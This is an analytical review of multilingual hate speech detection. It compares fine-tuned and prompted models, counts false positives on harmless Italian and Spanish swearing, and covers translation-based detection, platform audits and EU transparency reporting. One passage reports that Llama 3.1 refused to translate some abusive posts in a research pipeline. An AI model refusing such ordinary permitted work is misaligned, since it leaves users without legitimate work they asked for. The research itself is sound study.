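In the tests by Bokaei and colleagues, prompted models scored between 67 and 79 on Spanish, with GPT-4o at 75. LLaMA-3 did better on Spanish when prompted than after training on English, while both Gemma models did worse. All of them scored far below a detector trained on Spanish. Their scores also still varied by language, with 82 to 87 on English but 45 to 64 on Persian and 38 to 52 on Urdu.

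Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, provide results on the Spanish HatEval tweets that Nozza used, with women and immigrants merged:

| Detector | Macro-F1 on Spanish HatEval |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on English | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B without task training | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on other languages | 64.6 |
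| Qwen2.5-14B trained on machine-made labels in other languages | 67.8 |
| BERT trained on Spanish | 75.9 |

Qwen2.5-14B has 14 billion parameters, but without Spanish labels it still scored lower than a far smaller model trained with them. It also did not clearly outperform mBERT, which scored 63.2 on Nozza's merged Spanish tweets after training on English and Italian, though the two models were not tested on exactly the same tweets.

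The score of 36.2 is almost exactly what a detector would get by calling every tweet in this test set non-hateful. The model failed to find hateful tweets, whereas the problem in Nozza's Italian tests was false alarms. Dang and colleagues identify the model only as BERT. If it was the original English version, its failure on Spanish would be unsurprising.

In August 2026, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser's *From Specialization to Generalization* reported fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3-4B, on many hate speech tasks at once, using over 600,000 questions and answers made from 36 English datasets. On misogyny tweets from the 2018 AMI competition, the model scored 59.8 when only prompted, 78.4 after training on all the datasets except AMI, and 81.0 after training on AMI as well.

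These are AMI's English tweets, so the scores don't measure transfer to Italian. They do show that a change of dataset alone need not hurt performance much. Leaving out the labels of one English dataset lowered the score by only 2.6 points when the model had plenty of other English labels, whereas moving to another language has usually lowered scores far more.

Edman and colleagues found that, in other languages, the model classified worse after the full English training than with prompting alone. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally did better on HateCheck than the model without English training. The model seems to learn the task from a small amount of English training but become too specialized in English with much more.

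On HateCheck, the fully trained model did poorly on slurs in other languages but classified non-hateful sentences almost perfectly. Some of those sentences contain profanity, so the model may no longer misclassify harmless swearing as hateful. But a model that rarely flags anything in a foreign language would get the same results, and the poor results on slurs make this explanation plausible.

Edman and colleagues could not find a prompt with labelled examples that performed as well as their prompt without them. They cite a 2025 study by Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser in which the benefit of adding examples varied by language.

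### Slang and interjections

*Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2025) is the closest look at how prompted models handle slang. Rioplatense is the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Mixtral a definition of hate speech and twelve worked examples, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They compared both models with BETO fine-tuned on more than 36,000 local comments.

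| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 39.2 | 61.2 | 47.8 |
| Mixtral, prompted | 25.1 | 83.8 | 38.6 |

The prompted models found more of the hate speech but raised many more false alarms. Pérez and colleagues suspect that safety training makes such models oversensitive.

Regional slang did not seem to make detection worse. On comments about women, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 42 when the comment contained a regional expression and 25 when it did not. But this doesn't show that the model can tell harmless slang from hateful slang. Comments with regional expressions were hateful more often (16%, compared with 9% overall), which raises F1, and many of the expressions were slurs that make hatred easier to spot.

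One pair of examples is closer to the problem of interjections. *Ponga huevos* (literally "put eggs", with "eggs" meaning testicles) is a common way to urge on a footballer. When a reader posted it under a news story about the first trans woman to play in the Argentine championship, annotators judged it hateful. GPT-3.5 detected the mockery, which BETO had missed. But when another reader wrote that she would bring the team goals and plenty of "eggs", both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral interpreted the remark as praise. The models could evidently interpret the idiom and sometimes detect from context that it was an insult.

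GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old, and most of the other models in these studies are small or dated by late-2026 standards, so current models may well do better. None of these studies includes a count of a 2025 or 2026 model's errors on Italian or Spanish interjections. Such a test would take little effort. It would need harmless posts containing *porca puttana* or *puta* and misogynous posts containing the same words, preferably newly written, because the competition tweets have been public for years and may be in the models' training data.

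## What should those who moderate many languages do?

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 Italian posts in a day, of which 1% are hateful and another 2% contain a harmless taboo interjection. Suppose also that its detector wrongly flags 97% of those interjections, as Nozza's zero-shot detector did.

- The detector flags 1,940 of the 2,000 posts with harmless interjections.
- At best, it also flags all 1,000 hateful posts.
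- The share of its flags that are right is then at most 1,000 / 2,940, or 34%.

Any other false positives would lower that share. If the platform deletes whatever the detector flags, 1,940 people lose a post for swearing at a washing machine or a football result. If moderators check the flags first, they read almost two harmless posts for every hateful one.

A detector with the 1% error rate of Nozza's Italian-trained model would make only 20 of these false positives, which raises the ceiling to 98%. The ceiling also depends on how often people swear this way. If only 0.2% of posts contained a harmless interjection, even the zero-shot detector could reach 84%.

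### Combining English labels with Italian ones

A platform doesn't have to choose between English labels and Italian ones. For HATE-ITA, Nozza and colleagues gathered about 178,000 labelled English posts from six existing datasets and set a fifth of them aside for validation. They added a few thousand Italian tweets about women and immigrants, then tested every detector on Italian tweets. These are the macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

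| Model | English only | Italian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 57.27 | 59.25 | 81.23 |
| XLM-T | 56.45 | 63.52 | 83.34 |
| mBERT | 51.87 | 66.93 | 80.48 |

Training on more than 140,000 English posts did not make zero-shot transfer work, but adding a few thousand Italian posts raised the score by 24 points or more.

The Italian-only scores in HATE-ITA are suspiciously low, so the equally impressive gain over them may be exaggerated. In Nozza's 2021 experiments, mBERT trained on the merged Italian tweets scored 80.4, about the same as mBERT scores in HATE-ITA with all the English data added. That seems to contradict the conclusion by Nozza and colleagues that the small Italian datasets are not enough by themselves. The HATE-ITA scores are good evidence that a detector needs Italian labels, but much weaker evidence that English labels improve it on these tweets.

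English labels may still help with groups that the Italian data leave out. The XLM-R Large model trained on both languages gave these probabilities of hate to four Italian sentences:

| Sentence | Meaning | Probability of hate |
|---|---|---|
| *come si fa a rompere la lavatrice porca puttana* | the washing-machine complaint | 0.002 |
| *sei una porca e puttana* | "you are a pig and slut" | 0.925 |
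| *è arrivata l'insalata di finocchi* | "the fennel salad has arrived" | 0.080 |
| *sono arrivati i finocchi* | "the fennels have arrived", where "fennels" is also a slur for gay men | 0.960 |

Neither Italian dataset is about gay people, while the English data include roughly 22,000 posts about sexual orientation. The model may have combined what it learned from the English labels with its general knowledge of Italian. But four hand-picked sentences are weak evidence, and the last one could be a harmless post by a greengrocer. The two sentences about pigs and sluts also differ by the word *e* ("and"), so they don't show what the model would do if someone shouted *porca puttana* at a woman.

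In her 2021 paper, Nozza mainly warned against relying on transfer alone, but a year later she and her colleagues cited it as showing that combining languages in training can overcome the limits of zero-shot detectors. Her Spanish results support that reading, but her Italian results support it less well, because adding English tweets did not help there. She consistently advised training a detector on some labelled examples from the language it will work in.

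### How many labels are enough?

Röttger and colleagues, including Nozza, measured how much each additional label helps. They fine-tuned models on between 10 and 2,000 posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi or Arabic, and repeated each experiment with ten random samples. They first trained some of the models on 20,000 English posts.

The first couple of hundred labelled posts matter most. A model pretrained only on Italian scored 0.40 after training on 20 posts, 0.73 after 200 and 0.79 after 2,000. Training on English first helps when labels are very scarce. With 20 Italian posts, models trained on English first scored between 0.63 and 0.66, but with 200 the advantage had almost disappeared.

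Röttger and colleagues fitted a curve to these results. For the model pretrained only on Spanish, where N is the number of labelled Spanish posts, it is:

macro-F1 = 0.288 + 0.079 × ln(N)

Each doubling of N therefore adds about 0.055 to the predicted score, so the thousand labels needed to go from 1,000 posts to 2,000 add only as much as the ten needed to go from 10 to 20. The real returns shrink even faster, since the model scored 0.84 at 2,000 posts instead of the 0.89 the curve predicts.

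They also tested every model on the target-language version of HateCheck, which none of the models had been trained on. The table shows models trained first on English sentences that people wrote to fool a detector. Of the three English datasets, this one was the most useful on HateCheck.

| Language | Own test set: 20 posts | 200 | 2,000 | HateCheck: 20 posts | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
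| Spanish | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Arabic | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In Hindi and Arabic, more training data raised the models' scores on the dataset's own test posts but lowered them sharply on HateCheck, where the models ended up calling almost everything non-hateful. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data. The Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. The models may also have learned to flag posts too rarely, because 12% of the Hindi data and 22% of the Arabic data was hateful, compared with about 70% of HateCheck.

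The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Collect and label posts in the target language.
2. Label a small batch first, and check what it gains before labelling more.
3. Collect posts in several different ways, so that new labels add something new.
4. Start from a multilingual model and train it first on a language with plenty of labels.
5. Test on more than one dataset.

The second recommendation needs a supplement for interjections. If 2% of Italian posts contain a harmless interjection, a random batch of 200 will include about four such posts. A platform that knows about *porca puttana* would do better to search for the phrase and label some of the results, and to look for insulting uses as well, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat every post containing it as harmless.

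### Translating posts first

A platform with no labelled Italian posts could translate each post into English and run an English detector on the translation. Stappen and colleagues had some success with this in 2020. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities tried it in 17 languages. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

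| Method | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on data from the same source as the test posts | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Detector trained on other data | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Translation, then an English detector | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Translation did as well as a specially trained detector in Italian and nearly as well in Spanish. It beat detectors trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages.

That count overstates translation's advantage. In four of the 13 languages where translation won (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Such scores suggest a problem with the labels or the match between datasets. Translation still won in nine of the ten languages where the methods beat chance, which is a strong result. But the comparison favored translation, because the researchers picked the best combination of translator and detector for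 each language after seeing the test scores, and they had more combinations to choose from when translating.

Translation could solve the problem of interjections or recreate it. If the translator renders *porca puttana* as "damn it", the English detector can easily classify the post correctly, but if it writes "pig slut", the detector will probably flag the post. The study doesn't show which happens, because it treats toxicity and hate speech as a single task, and a detector can score well on toxicity while flagging a lot of harmless swearing.

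Some translation models also refuse to translate abusive text. Llama 3.1 refused some of the posts, so those posts never reached the detector. After further training on translation, it translated every previously refused post that human annotators checked, but this training also made detection less accurate in some languages with little data.

### Performance on an ordinary day

Most of these scores come from test sets with far more hate speech than real traffic. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *HateDay* from random samples of all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, so the 1% in the Italian example is reasonable.

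They measured average precision, which summarises how precise a detector is as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets, here less than 2%. The table shows the results for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service that performed best in most of the languages.

| Language | Research datasets | HateCheck | One day of Twitter |
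|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | – | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish (not supported) | 31.4 | – | 6.5 |

Italian isn't among the languages tested. Spanish does comparatively well, and English, which has by far the most labelled data, is near the bottom. Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance, which depended more on whether research datasets covered the groups that people actually attack. The researchers count attacks on political groups as hate speech, for example, but most research datasets contain few of these, so part of the poor performance comes from a difference in definition. The samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to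 430 for India, which makes the exact scores uncertain.

Offensive but non-hateful tweets were a major source of false positives. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample. They were much more common than hate speech, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese. This category is much wider than taboo interjections, since it includes personal insults as well as swearing. Still, these results show that confusion between crude and hateful language is a large problem outside Nozza's datasets.

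Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should not let public detectors delete posts automatically. Human review works better but is expensive. To catch more than 80% of the hate speech, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. For English, that means 5.1 million tweets a day. If they read 1%, they would catch only 20% to 40% in most of the samples. Platforms have private detectors, user reports and account histories, so they may need less review.

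### Audits of moderation systems

Nozza tested only detectors she had trained herself, so her paper cannot show how often platforms make this mistake. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested AutoMod, which the live-streaming platform Twitch offers for blocking chat messages. They sent more than 107,000 English comments through private channels, and AutoMod at its strictest setting blocked only 22% of the hateful ones.

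Twitch's AutoMod was much harsher on harmless uses of sensitive words. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 expressions that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences with them, such as educational or encouraging ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of some sensitive words. When they took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, AutoMod blocked all of them.

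So at least one live product has the fault Nozza described, even in English. It reacts to words with little regard for how they are used. The 98.5% figure applies only to sentences written to be difficult. On a dataset of real comments, AutoMod let through 91% of the non-hateful ones.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They report that platforms are replacing Perspective API, which is being phased out, with large language models. They tested four general-purpose models and four built for moderation on 300 posts, each containing one of three English slurs, and compared the models' judgements with those of people from the targeted groups. Agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

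Explaining reclamation in the prompt improved the results for some models and worsened them for others. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most, but only because it gave lower scores to both reclaimed and hateful uses. A platform that tells its model that *porca puttana* is usually harmless should therefore check whether the model distinguishes harmless uses from hateful ones or just flags the phrase less often.

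Reclaimed slurs are probably harder than interjections, because their meaning often depends on who is speaking. A reader can tell that the tweet about the broken washing machine isn't about women without knowing who wrote it. The Chance and Chang audits also used older models such as GPT-4o, tested none of them inside a platform, and included no Italian or Spanish.

### What platforms must report

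European law requires some public reporting of accuracy in other languages. Under Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online services must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). Article 42 also requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give accuracy figures "broken down by each official language of the Member States" (quoted in Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

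Trujillo and colleagues checked the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common template. The platforms calculated these overall figures themselves:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.730 | 24 languages |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 7 languages |
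| LinkedIn | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.870 | unclear |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | by country |
| Snapchat | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.950 | by country |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.002 | by country |
| Pinterest | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.930 | none |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, including Italian and Spanish. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying in one place that it reported 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Country figures are an acceptable substitute for language figures in Italy, but they are much less useful in multilingual Belgium. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts.

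Facebook's figures show why accuracy can be misleading. Its automated systems are "100%" accurate but miss almost half of what they should catch. YouTube's recall for users' posts is practically zero, while its separate figure for advertisements is close to 1, so the platforms may not all be measuring the same thing.

Appeals are another sign of how often platforms get it wrong. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the law took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them. That figure isn't an error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. It also covers every kind of decision, from spam to nudity.

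The precision figures are just as broad, so a platform could report 0.96 overall and still get most of its flags for misogyny in Italian wrong. If it flagged a million posts, 40,000 of the flags would be mistaken, and the 1,940 harmless interjections from the example would account for less than 5% of those mistakes. To expose the problem, a platform would have to publish, for each language, its false-positive rate for hate speech on harmless posts that contain common swear words.
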